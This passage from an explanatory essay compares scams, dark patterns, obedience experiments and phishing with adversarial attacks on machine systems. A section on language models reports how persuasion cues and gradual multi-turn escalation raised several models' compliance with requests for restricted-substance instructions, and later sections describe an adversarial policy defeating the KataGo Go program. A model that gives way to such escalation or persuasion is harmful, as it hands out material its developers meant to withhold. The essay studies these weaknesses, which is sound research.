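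### A confidence trick from first contact to final fee

The adversary in the trust game repaid generously and then kept everything, as an investment fraudster does. In *Understanding scam victims*, Stajano and Wilson (2011) analysed scams like those Wilson demonstrated on British television and identified seven principles behind them. Fraudsters distract their victims and exploit their obedience to apparent authority, their tendency to follow the crowd, their kindness, and their needs and greed. They also rush victims into deciding before they can think. They may involve victims in something dishonest, such as buying stolen goods, so that they are afraid to call the police.

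The table applies these principles to the cryptocurrency investment scam that the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes.

| Stage | What the fraudsters do | Principle that may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Write by text message, social media or dating app, then move to a private messaging platform | Need: the target may want company or money |
| Introduction | Bring the target into a group of supposed industry insiders | The crowd, and deference to experts |
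| First payments | Show false profits on a fake trading platform | Distraction: a rising balance draws attention away from whether the money can be withdrawn |
| Larger payments | Offer loans so that the target can invest more | Greed |
| Withdrawal | Demand taxes and fees before releasing any money | Obedience to apparent authority |
| Aftermath | Offer, for a price, to recover the lost funds | Need, now greater than before |

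Each payment also makes it harder for the victim to stop. These scams are reproducible, since criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run them on a large scale, using trafficked people as forced labour.

Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to this type of scam in 2025. Reported losses from all online fraud were $17.7 billion, about 85% of the $20.9 billion lost to all internet crime. These totals come from complaints, so they leave out victims who didn't report their losses.

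The forged invoice falls largely under what the FBI calls business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. This type of fraud led to 24,768 complaints and $3.05 billion in losses, about $123,000 per complaint. Investment fraud averaged a similar $118,500 per complaint, but phishing, which mostly involves single deceptive messages, averaged only about $1,100. Part of the gap arises because phishing can be the first step in a crime that the statistics list under another heading. Even so, the largest losses seem to come from deceptions that are tailored to a particular victim or develop over weeks, unlike an attack on a classifier with one altered picture.

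### Dark patterns

Some legitimate businesses use milder versions of the same methods. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, define dark patterns as user interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse people, make it hard for them to express their real preferences, or manipulate them into certain actions. A countdown timer that restarts when it reaches zero is one example.

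In *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues searched about 11,000 shopping websites for dark patterns. They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 sites (11.1% of those searched), according to *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022). Their method relied on text, so it would have missed tricks that depend only on colour or layout.

Luguri and Strahilevitz tested how well dark patterns work by offering people an identity-theft protection plan. Participants believed their own money was at stake, although nobody had to pay. Compared with a neutral design, mild dark patterns more than doubled the share who enrolled, and aggressive ones nearly quadrupled it. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it hard to refuse were among the most effective methods. When dark patterns were used, the plan's price had little effect on enrollment.

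*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* found that aggressive dark patterns made people angry but mild ones did not. Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild designs. A company that wants to keep its customers may therefore earn more from mild designs, which customers are less likely to recognise and complain about.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. Built In's *How Much Can We Regulate Dark Patterns?* explains that designs that manipulate people without deceiving them are harder to prosecute. In the largest case so far, the FTC accused Amazon of enrolling people in its Prime subscription without their consent and making it difficult to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing.

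### A/B testing as a search over human behaviour

A company can develop a dark pattern without any theory of human weakness. In an A/B test, a website randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page, then keeps the version that more people respond to. Repeating this with new variations amounts to a black-box attack by repeated queries, much as birds select for cuckoo eggs that resemble their own by rejecting those that don't.

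Scale removes much of the difficulty that experimenters face with a single viewer. Suppose that 10% of visitors sign up and that a new button raises this to 10.5%. With n visitors per version, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.105 × 0.895) / n],

so the improvement equals two standard errors once n reaches about 29,400. A site with a million visitors a day can collect that many for both versions in under two hours. If 15 successive changes each raised sign-ups by 5% in relative terms, the rate would slightly more than double (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08), about as much as the mild dark patterns achieved.

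Many of these changes may be harmless, such as clearer instructions or a faster page. But if the company counts only sign-ups, the search will keep changes that make visitors miss a fee as well as those that help them understand the offer. Measuring cancellations, refund requests and complaints as well would help to distinguish the two. If the designers never intended to confuse anyone, a confusing design would fall outside Luguri and Strahilevitz's definition of a dark pattern, but it could still exploit visitors' judgment.

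An ordinary A/B test is meant to find the one page that works best on average. Software that talks with each customer could instead adjust its approach after every reply, as the adversary in the trust game did. The experiment with misled teams suggests that this is feasible but doesn't show how well it would work in a shop.

### Where the comparison with adversarial examples breaks down

When an exploit targets people's judgment, they can usually see everything it presents to them, such as a fake trading platform or a pre-ticked box. The attacker hides a fact or an intention, whereas an attack on an image classifier hides the change itself or makes it look meaningless. This also means that no general norm exists for measuring the size of the attack. The limit of 25 rewards per square served this purpose in one artificial game, but nobody has an equivalent for a conversation.

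Exploits of judgment also have statistical effects, mostly changing how many people make a certain choice. A white-box attack, by contrast, can make an undefended network misclassify nearly every picture it is given. Even in the competition, some players strongly preferred the target and others hardly preferred it at all. A fraudster can succeed by approaching thousands of people, but he could not count on controlling a particular person.

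Finally, people learn during an attack. An ordinary classifier keeps the same parameters and repeats its error whenever it receives the same picture, but a customer who finds an unwanted charge may read the next page more carefully. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method. They fitted the learner model to people nobody was trying to manipulate, so its predictions may fail once an adversary puts players in unfamiliar situations.

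Opponents of regulation rely on this capacity to learn. According to *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, by Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, these opponents believe that motivated consumers can and will protect themselves. But people can only learn from mistakes they notice, and the lack of anger at mild dark patterns suggests that many go unnoticed. Fraud victims eventually find out, but criminals approach some of them again, offering to recover their lost money.

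## Situational pressure and step-by-step escalation

Unlike fraud victims, who act on false beliefs, people under social pressure sometimes do what they think is wrong while knowing most of the relevant facts. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* defines obedience as a willingness to meet a legitimate authority's demands even when they conflict with one's own values, and describes the experience of conflict as a typical part of it. Someone who feels that conflict and gives in has kept their moral view but failed to act on it, which is different from coming to think, at least for the moment, that the act is justified.

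### Milgram's experiments

In 1963, the psychologist Stanley Milgram published an experiment with 40 men who thought they were helping with a study of punishment and learning at Yale University. Each man acted as a teacher and had to press the next of 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15, whenever a "learner" in the next room gave a wrong answer in a memory test. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four scripted prods, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". Twenty-six of the 40 men continued to 450 volts.

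Milgram then varied the procedure. Most versions had only 20 or 40 participants, so the rates are rough.

| Version | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person presses the switch | 92.5% |
| Learner out of sight, pounds on the wall at 300 volts (the 1963 experiment) | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Teacher must hold the learner's hand on a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | About 20% |
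| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to continue | 10% |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 2.5% |
| Two experimenters disagree about continuing | 0% |

In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined data from 21 conditions of Milgram's obedience experiments, with 740 participants in total. They found that 43.6% went to the maximum shock, so most refused at some point. Obedience depended on how directive, legitimate and consistent the experimenter was, how far away he was, and whether others pressed the teacher to disobey. It also depended on how directly the teacher acted on the learner and how close the two were, both physically and personally. In line with this, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) reports that people could be less obedient when they taught the learner as well as tested them.

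The version in which teachers chose the voltage comes close to directly testing whether the procedure exploits people's judgment. The machine was the same, but nobody ordered the teachers to increase the shock, and one in 40 used the highest switch. People evidently did not want to give such shocks, and small steps were not enough to make them do so without someone demanding each one.

Later researchers considered the full procedure too distressing to repeat. Burger (2009) stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be released, because 79% of the people who passed that point in Milgram's experiments continued to 450 volts. In Burger's basic condition, 70% were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent. When participants first saw someone else refuse, 63% were still ready to continue, a much smaller drop than Milgram found when two people refused.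 Doliński and colleagues (2017) used ten switches in Poland, and 72 of 80 people pressed them all. This figure isn't directly comparable with Burger's, because pressing the 150-volt switch takes less obedience than being ready to go past it. Both studies suggest that people still obey early orders, but neither tested whether people today would continue to 450 volts.

### Belief in the shocks and belief in the science

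Gina Perry, who co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*, found in Milgram's archive that the experimenter often went beyond his script and kept pressing people who had refused. She also drew attention to participants' doubts about whether the shocks were real. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, 56% said they had fully believed that the learner was receiving painful shocks, and 24% said they had thought it likely. In 2020, Perry and colleagues reanalysed an unpublished comparison by one of Milgram's assistants and showed that people who fully believed the shocks were real tended to be less obedient.

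If Milgram's obedient participants saw through the deception, they did nothing they thought wrong. But they answered the questionnaire after the experiment, when anyone who had gone to 450 volts had a good reason to remember having doubts. A 1972 experiment also suggests that doubts don't explain all of the obedience. Sheridan and King had 26 students give real shocks to a puppy they could see, and 20 went to the highest level. A puppy isn't a person, so this shows only that obedience of this kind doesn't require a fake victim.

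*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes Milgram's suggestion that obedience may be "a prepotent impulse overriding training in ethics, sympathy, and moral conduct". Milgram later proposed that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), Haslam and Reicher argue instead that people do harm when they identify with an authority that presents the harm as virtuous. On this "engaged followership" account, Milgram's participants kept giving shocks because they believed in the scientific project.

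The two accounts make different predictions about direct orders. The fourth prod, which most resembles an order, mostly fails, although it should work best if people simply obey. *Shock Treatment*, a 2015 restaging with 14 professional actors immersed in their characters, found that nearly everyone refused after hearing it. Identifying more with the experimenter than with the learner also predicted how far the actors went. However, actors playing characters are weak evidence about ordinary people, and only people who have already resisted three times hear the fourth prod.

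In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) directly varied participants' belief in the project by describing the research as either neuroscience, which people see as typical science, or social science, which they see as less typical. Participants then did an online task modelled on Milgram's. In the first two studies, they completed more trials when the research was described as neuroscience, but the third study did not replicate this. Identification with the project therefore probably plays some part, but the experimental evidence is less consistent than the theory suggests.

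Neither account fits every participant. Many of Milgram's participants sweated, trembled and argued while continuing, which looks like a failure to act on their own judgment. About 84% later said they were glad to have taken part, which might show that they endorsed the project, though they said so after Milgram had sent them a report explaining its importance.

Acting against one's views can also change them. In *A multilab replication of the induced compliance paradigm* (2024), people who wrote an essay against their own position afterwards held different attitudes from people who wrote a neutral one. A participant's approval after the event is therefore poor evidence of what they believed before it. The classic explanation, cognitive dissonance, is that people adjust their views to justify what they freely chose to do, but the results cast doubt on whether this method provides robust evidence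 for that explanation.

### From a small request to a large one

Every obedient teacher in Milgram's experiments began with a harmless 15 volts. Freedman and Fraser (1966) studied the effect of a small first step without an authority present. They telephoned housewives and asked them to let several men into their homes to list all their household products. About 22% agreed when this was the first request, but 53% agreed if they had answered a few questions about soap several days earlier. The visit was accepted by 33% of women who had only agreed to answer the questions and 28% of those who had only heard about the organisation. Familiarity with the caller therefore explains little of the increase.

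In a second experiment, the large request was to put up a big road-safety billboard in the front garden. When asked directly, 4 of 24 people agreed, compared with 19 of 25 who had first accepted a small sign about safe driving. A different person made the second request, two weeks later. The tendency to agree to a large request after accepting a small one became known as the foot-in-the-door effect.

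These groups were small, so the difference of 59 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 22 points. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.59 between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one. Later meta-analyses put the average correlation at roughly 0.1 to 0.2. With equal groups and an overall agreement rate of 50%, a correlation of 0.15 means agreement rises from 42.5% to 57.5%. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that nobody has reproduced the original effect size. In its own direct replication, the technique worked in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland.

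Step-by-step escalation could work in at least three ways. People may want to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to (commitment). They may infer from their own behaviour that they are the sort of person who helps (self-perception). Or each request may differ so little from the last that there never seems to be a right point to stop.

The billboard experiment makes loyalty to a particular requester an unlikely explanation, since the second person appeared to have no connection with the first. If self-perception explains the effect, payment should remove it, because people can tell themselves they did it for the money. In a 1979 experiment, 45% of people agreed to a 25-minute interview when asked directly. After a short unpaid interview, 64% agreed, but after a short paid one, 33% did. Gorassini and Olson tested the theory more directly in 1995 and found evidence against it.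 Doing a small favour made some people see themselves as more altruistic and made some more willing to help again, but these were not the same people. Dolinski adds that people normally face several requests a day and refuse some of them, so it is unclear why one petition or sign should define their view of themselves two weeks later.

The lack of a stopping point matters more in Milgram's procedure, where the steps come within minutes of each other. The second switch doubles the first shock, but the last raises the previous one by only about 3%. A participant who refuses at 300 volts also has to explain why 285 was acceptable. Someone who compares each shock only with the one before it may never find a reason to stop. Deciding beforehand never to exceed 150 volts would make them stop after ten switches. A perturbation budget similarly limits the total change to a picture, however many small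 steps the search takes.

If this explanation is right, people should stop mainly where something other than the voltage changes, and in Milgram's experiments they did. In the 1963 experiment, the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts, and all 14 refusals came between that point and 375 volts. In versions where the learner protested aloud, refusals were most common at 150 volts, when he first asked to be let out. But Milgram's main versions all used the same 15-volt steps, so we can't tell from them how many people would have obeyed an order to begin at 450 volts.

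### Orders by telephone

For at least ten years, starting in 1994, a man telephoned American restaurants and grocery stores, claimed to be a police officer, and persuaded managers to search and humiliate employees. More than 70 such calls were reported in 30 states, mostly to fast-food restaurants in small towns. The best-documented call, to a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in 2004, began with an accusation of theft and lasted more than three hours, with increasingly abusive instructions. It ended after a maintenance worker refused to take part. Police arrested a suspect, but a jury acquitted him of all charges. Police reported that the calls then stopped.

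The people who obeyed these calls would have refused if they had known who was calling, so the calls exploited their judgment. The calls also combined a false belief about the caller with pressure and gradual escalation, and the record does not show how much each contributed. The rate of obedience is unknown too, because nobody knows how many managers hung up without reporting the call. Most of Milgram's participants disobeyed orders given by telephone, but a caller who can try many restaurants needs only a few people to obey.

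### Persuasion and escalation in language models

Language models are trained to refuse certain requests, but the wording of a request can affect whether they refuse it. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles of persuasion, which the psychologist Robert Cialdini described in people, in *Call Me A Jerk*. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied 33.3% of the time without a persuasive cue and 72.0% of the time with one.

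In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with three newer reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They used six regulated substances and ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and version of the request, for a total of 126,000. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

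| Principle | Cue added to the request | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The request comes from a famous expert | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has already granted a milder request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour done for the model | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Little time left | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Others commonly do the same | 57% | 76% |
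| Unity | The request comes from a relative | 23% | 45% |

Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant, so the effect is not specific to one company's training. But compliance without the cue ranged from 19% to 57% for the same six substances, so supposedly neutral changes of wording mattered as much as persuasion did. The researchers also chose substances that models sometimes refused to explain and sometimes explained, and persuasion might have less effect on a clearly dangerous request. All three models are smaller ones, and their developers' strongest systems may behave differently.

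Persuasion raised compliance by 16 points in the 2026 study, compared with nearly 39 in the 2025 study. Meincke and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the newer models' reasoning and partly to the earlier study's inclusion of an easier request, for an insult. The easier request can't account for much of the gap, because Schneier's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* reports that compliance with the earlier study's drug request alone rose 38 points, from 38.5% to 76.5%. The newer models sometimes identified the flattery in their reasoning, but persuasion still worked on average.

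Commitment had the largest effect and is the closest equivalent of the foot in the door. The rise from 47% to 83% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38, well above the human average, although the tasks are too different to compare strictly. The model's earlier answer remains in the text it is continuing and may act as an example to follow, much as a few sample sentences changed Chinchilla's answers in Lampinen's grammar tests. This would be a simpler explanation than a wish to be consistent. Freedman and Fraser included extra groups to rule out familiarity as the cause. An equivalent control for models would begin with a harmless, unrelated question that the model answers in full.

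In 2024, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan showed that a conversation that starts harmlessly and escalates by building on the model's own replies can lead models to produce material they would refuse if asked directly. Models can also go wrong in long conversations without an attacker. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues gave models the details of a task over several messages instead of all at once, and average performance fell by 39%. The models often made an early assumption and then relied on it too heavily.

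Research on Milgram's own scenario is harder to interpret. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had a version of GPT-3 write out what participants in such an experiment would do, and most of the simulated participants obeyed to the end. The model was predicting human behaviour rather than following orders itself.

### Imitation or a shared structure

Meincke and colleagues think the resemblance most likely comes from training. Human writing is full of people who defer to experts, return favours and keep their commitments, and human raters reward polite and cooperative answers during later training. A model could learn these patterns without any of the motives that produce them in people.

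The resemblance could also come from the structure of the situation. Any system that judges each step mainly against the last can drift a long way without accepting a large change, whatever it learned from human text. This explanation fits escalation well, but it does not explain why a request from a relative would succeed more often than one from a stranger. Imitation therefore probably explains more of the persuasion results.

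An experiment could help distinguish between the two explanations. If models imitate people, mentioning a payment for the first favour should weaken the effect of commitment, as it did in 1979. If the structure is responsible, payment should make little difference, but smaller steps should increase compliance, and the effect should vanish when the model judges the final request without the earlier conversation. Developers can have a separate copy of the model check the last request without that history. A person can't forget the previous 20 switches, but can set a limit before pressing the first or ask someone who has just entered the room for their judgement.

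## Whether intelligence and expertise protect against deception

Fraud and social pressure work on many people, but perhaps less well on the most able. Even if intelligent people make fewer errors of judgment in general, they may not be harder to deceive on purpose, because a deceiver can exploit the errors they still make. Someone who sees through ordinary swindlers may still be fooled by a deceiver of equal ability.

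### Cognitive ability and bias

*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many well-known biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. These included framing, anchoring, the sunk-cost effect (continuing with a bad plan because of what one has already spent) and myside bias (judging evidence in a way that favours one's own side). In a further experiment, people with higher cognitive ability avoided some errors more often, such as belief bias (accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable).

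Whether intelligence appears to protect people depends on how researchers run the test. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, effects such as framing and anchoring are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem. Someone who reads both that a programme will save 200 of 600 people and that 400 will die can notice that the descriptions are equivalent. Real deceivers show people only one version, which gives them no clue that the wording matters.

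Many of these participants were university students, who vary less in ability than the general population, which shrinks correlations. A correlation of 0.30 between ability and a bias in the population would fall to about 0.16 in a group whose ability varied half as much. Burgoyne (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, notes that scores on tests of rationality correlate positively with scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems. Intelligence therefore seems to help against some errors, mainly when people can tell there is something to work out.

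Intelligence does not seem to help people judge their own susceptibility. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) asked people how prone they and others were to various biases. Most thought others were more prone, and this "bias blind spot" was larger in people with higher cognitive ability. Someone with high ability who claims to be less biased than average could be right, but people with larger blind spots generally did no better on tests of the biases themselves. A *New Yorker* article presented the study as showing that clever people are more biased. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the researchers had said that most biases decrease with ability.

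### Whether ability can make errors worse

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) tested whether people who are good with numbers use that skill to defend their political views. They randomly assigned 1,111 American adults to one of two problems. One group saw results from a fictional skin cream trial.

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

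In one experiment, one group judged whether a skin cream worked from data on people who had or hadn't used it. The largest number in the data suggested that it did, but 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of non-users. Another group saw the same numbers as results for cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. Numerate people solved the skin-cream problem more often than others did, but their success on the gun problem depended heavily on whether the correct answer suited their politics. When it did, highly numerate people were about 45 percentage points more likely to solve the problem, and less numerate people were about 25 points more likely.

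*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) describes motivated numeracy as the selective use of reasoning capacity to protect valued beliefs. Kahan and Peters found the same pattern in a new sample, but Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, did not. Their participants favoured their own side, but the more numerate ones did so no more than the rest. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the blog of Kahan's own research group, questioned whether theirs was a convincing replication. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested a large sample chosen to represent the US population and found no link. These studies do not establish that numeracy makes partisan bias worse, but none suggests that it eliminates the bias.

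### Who loses money

In the US Federal Trade Commission's data for 2023, 44% of fraud reports from people in their twenties involved a loss, compared with 25% from people in their seventies. The typical loss was larger for the older group, at $803 compared with $480. Because the percentages are shares of reports, the gap between them may arise because older people report more of the attempts they saw through.

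Education does not protect against every kind of fraud. A 2011 study for AARP, an American organisation for older people, found that victims of investment fraud tended to be better educated and richer than the general public, while victims of lottery fraud tended to be less educated. An earlier American study found that investment-fraud victims scored higher on financial literacy than non-victims. Fraudsters look for people with money to invest, who tend to know more about investing, so knowledge could still help the people they approach. Engels, Kumar and Philip (2020) found a small benefit, with an increase of one standard deviation in financial knowledge raising the probability of detecting fraud by three percentage points.

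The psychologist Stephen Greenspan had just published a book on gullibility when he learned that he had lost part of his retirement savings to Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Madoff's victims also included banks and professional fund managers.

### Training people to spot phishing

Employers try to teach staff about phishing by sending them fake phishing emails and showing advice to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) evaluated this approach at a large Californian hospital system. The hospital system randomly assigned 19,789 employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking. Each employee received about one fake email a month for eight months.

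Trained employees clicked on phishing emails at a rate 1.7 percentage points lower than untrained ones. The content of the email mattered far more. A message about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. For the vacation message, the click rate was 31.0% without training and between 29.9% and 32.0% with it. How recently someone had taken the compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference to whether they clicked.

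More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, so the trial is weak evidence of how much an attentive learner could gain. People who had completed an interactive session were later 19% less likely to click than others assigned the same kind of training, but more careful people may also be more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues also review a 15-month study by Lain and colleagues of 14,000 employees, in which trained staff did worse than untrained staff.

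By the end, 56% of the hospital's employees had clicked at least once. Their overall click rate was about 12.7% per email, and if everyone had been equally likely to click, nearly two thirds would have done so at least once. Some people were therefore more careful than others, but hundreds who had avoided seven emails clicked on the eighth. The trial didn't measure intelligence, and a click doesn't necessarily lead to a financial loss, but the results suggest that an attacker who keeps trying different stories will eventually get most of a workforce to click.

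### Mercier's case for vigilance

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than such results imply. He reasons that communication could survive over evolutionary time only if listeners checked what they heard, because speakers would otherwise exploit them until they were better off not listening. People compare claims with what they already believe, weigh the arguments, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has a reason to lie. On this view, they err more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information.

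Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American elections. Their best estimate of the effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero. Historical research on Nazi Germany found that antisemitic radio propaganda worked where antisemitism was already common and could backfire elsewhere.

Other evidence is less favourable to Mercier. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) estimated that the arrival of Fox News on local cable systems raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the 2000 presidential election. Repetition also makes false statements seem truer, sometimes even to people who know the correct answer. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Bond and DePaulo found that people judging from a speaker's behaviour told lies from truths with 54% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and that professionals such as police officers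 did no better than students. Mercier can reply that vigilant people rely on the content of a message and the speaker's motives rather than nervous gestures.

Mercier's evidence shows that it is hard to change millions of minds with one message. It doesn't cover fraud, because a fraudster needs only a few victims and can adapt the story to each. A good fraudster also supplies the evidence that a vigilant person would check. False profits on a trading platform make the investment appear to work, and a small early withdrawal makes the money appear real.

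### Scientists and conjurors

Some distinguished scientists have endorsed psychics after testing them in person. William Crookes, the chemist who discovered thallium, vouched for several mediums in the 1870s. The astrophysicist Johann Zöllner thought the medium Henry Slade could move objects through a fourth dimension. In 1974, the laser physicists Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff published experiments in *Nature* that they took as evidence that the spoon-bender Uri Geller had extrasensory perception.

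The magician James Randi tested this weakness with a hoax called Project Alpha. In 1979, a parapsychology laboratory opened at Washington University in St. Louis with a $500,000 gift, under the physicist Peter Phillips. Randi arranged for two teenage conjurors, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, to volunteer there as psychics. He also sent Phillips a list of precautions and offered to help, but the laboratory initially worked without him. Shaw and Edwards switched labels on spoons, bent metal when nobody was looking and tampered with sealed envelopes. They had agreed to confess if anyone asked whether they were cheating. Their apparent powers largely disappeared when the laboratory tightened its procedures in 1981, and Randi revealed the hoax in 1983. Phillips's team had described its early work as exploratory and never claimed proof, so the hoax exposed weak controls more than a false published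 conclusion.

Knowledge of nature is poor preparation for catching a conjuror because natural disturbances do not depend on whether the experimenter is watching. If a camera misses 1% of the trials in an experiment, a random disturbance that spoils 1% of all trials will spoil about 1% of the unwatched ones, so the gap hardly matters. A conjuror can perform all his tricks in the unwatched trials. Random noise differs from a perturbation computed to fool a model in the same way, and physicists have much more practice with noise.

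Training in deception helps more, since a magician knows many of the methods and where to look for them, but it doesn't protect completely. On the television programme *Fool Us*, Penn and Teller, who have decades of experience, regularly fail to explain tricks that other professional magicians perform for them. Even against an equally skilled opponent, the person who prepares the trick has an advantage, because they need only one method that the other has not considered.

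### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

The clearest test of whether much greater ability brings robustness comes from Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when an attack on it was developed, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search explores possible continuations. With a few thousand search steps per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

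Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies, but not access the network's parameters or gradients. The researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved, because an adversary that loses every game learns little.

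The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues closed this loophole with a fixed rule and trained a new adversary, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training had taken. The new adversary got KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before the capture.

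| KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. At ten million steps, a move takes more than an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, so extra search helps but is not a practical defence.

The adversary is otherwise a bad player, and human amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, studied its games and learned to make rings himself. Without computer help during play, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving the bot an enormous advantage of nine extra stones at the start. Others have since used the strategy against several other strong Go programs. Without human help, the adversary did less well against other programs, winning 6.1% of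 its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

### Why average strength hides the weakness

KataGo practised against an opponent with its own habits, so it rarely had to judge the kind of ring that the adversary builds. Suppose that such a position arises in a share q of its games, that it wins a fraction v of those games, and that it wins a fraction w of the others. Its average win rate is then

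(1 − q) · w + q · v.

If q is one in 100,000, even losing every such game lowers the average win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points. Ordinary matches will not reveal the weakness, and such rare losses give training little signal to correct it. An opponent who can force the position every time raises q to nearly 1, and the win rate falls to v. Skill at Go in other positions doesn't help, and the adversary doesn't need that skill.

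This also explains how an amateur can beat the adversary, the adversary can beat KataGo, and KataGo can beat the amateur. Because of this cycle, no single ranking of Go players by strength can predict the winner of every match.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

After the attack became public, KataGo's developer had the program start 0.08% of its practice games from positions containing such rings. The original adversary soon lost almost every game, but it recovered after Wang and colleagues trained it further.

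Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the first of those two, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the second, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which uses self-attention, in case the rings exploited a weakness of convolution.

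| Defended program | New attack | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, by a separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
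| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was a new kind of attack. KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The other attacks were variations on the ring. KataGo's developer confirmed this for two of them in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' plain-language account. These variations look much alike to people, who find them about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo treated them as separate problems.

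The transformer also failed, so convolution alone does not explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because it may leave a program stuck with a method of judging groups that fails when they form rings. They suggest training against a wider population of opponents, or letting the program adapt during an attack.

### What greater capability does and does not buy

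Go should have been a favourable case for robustness, because KataGo plays far better than people, its opponents can only make legal moves, and the game trains players to expect opposition. KataGo's failure is strong evidence that higher average ability does not automatically bring robustness. It is weaker evidence about people, or about machines that learn differently. A novice can learn to avoid the ring from a short explanation, whereas KataGo needed many examples and still failed on variations. Phillips's laboratory also improved once it took a conjuror's advice. Swindlers also can't practise for thousands of games against a frozen copy of their victim, as KataGo's attackers could.

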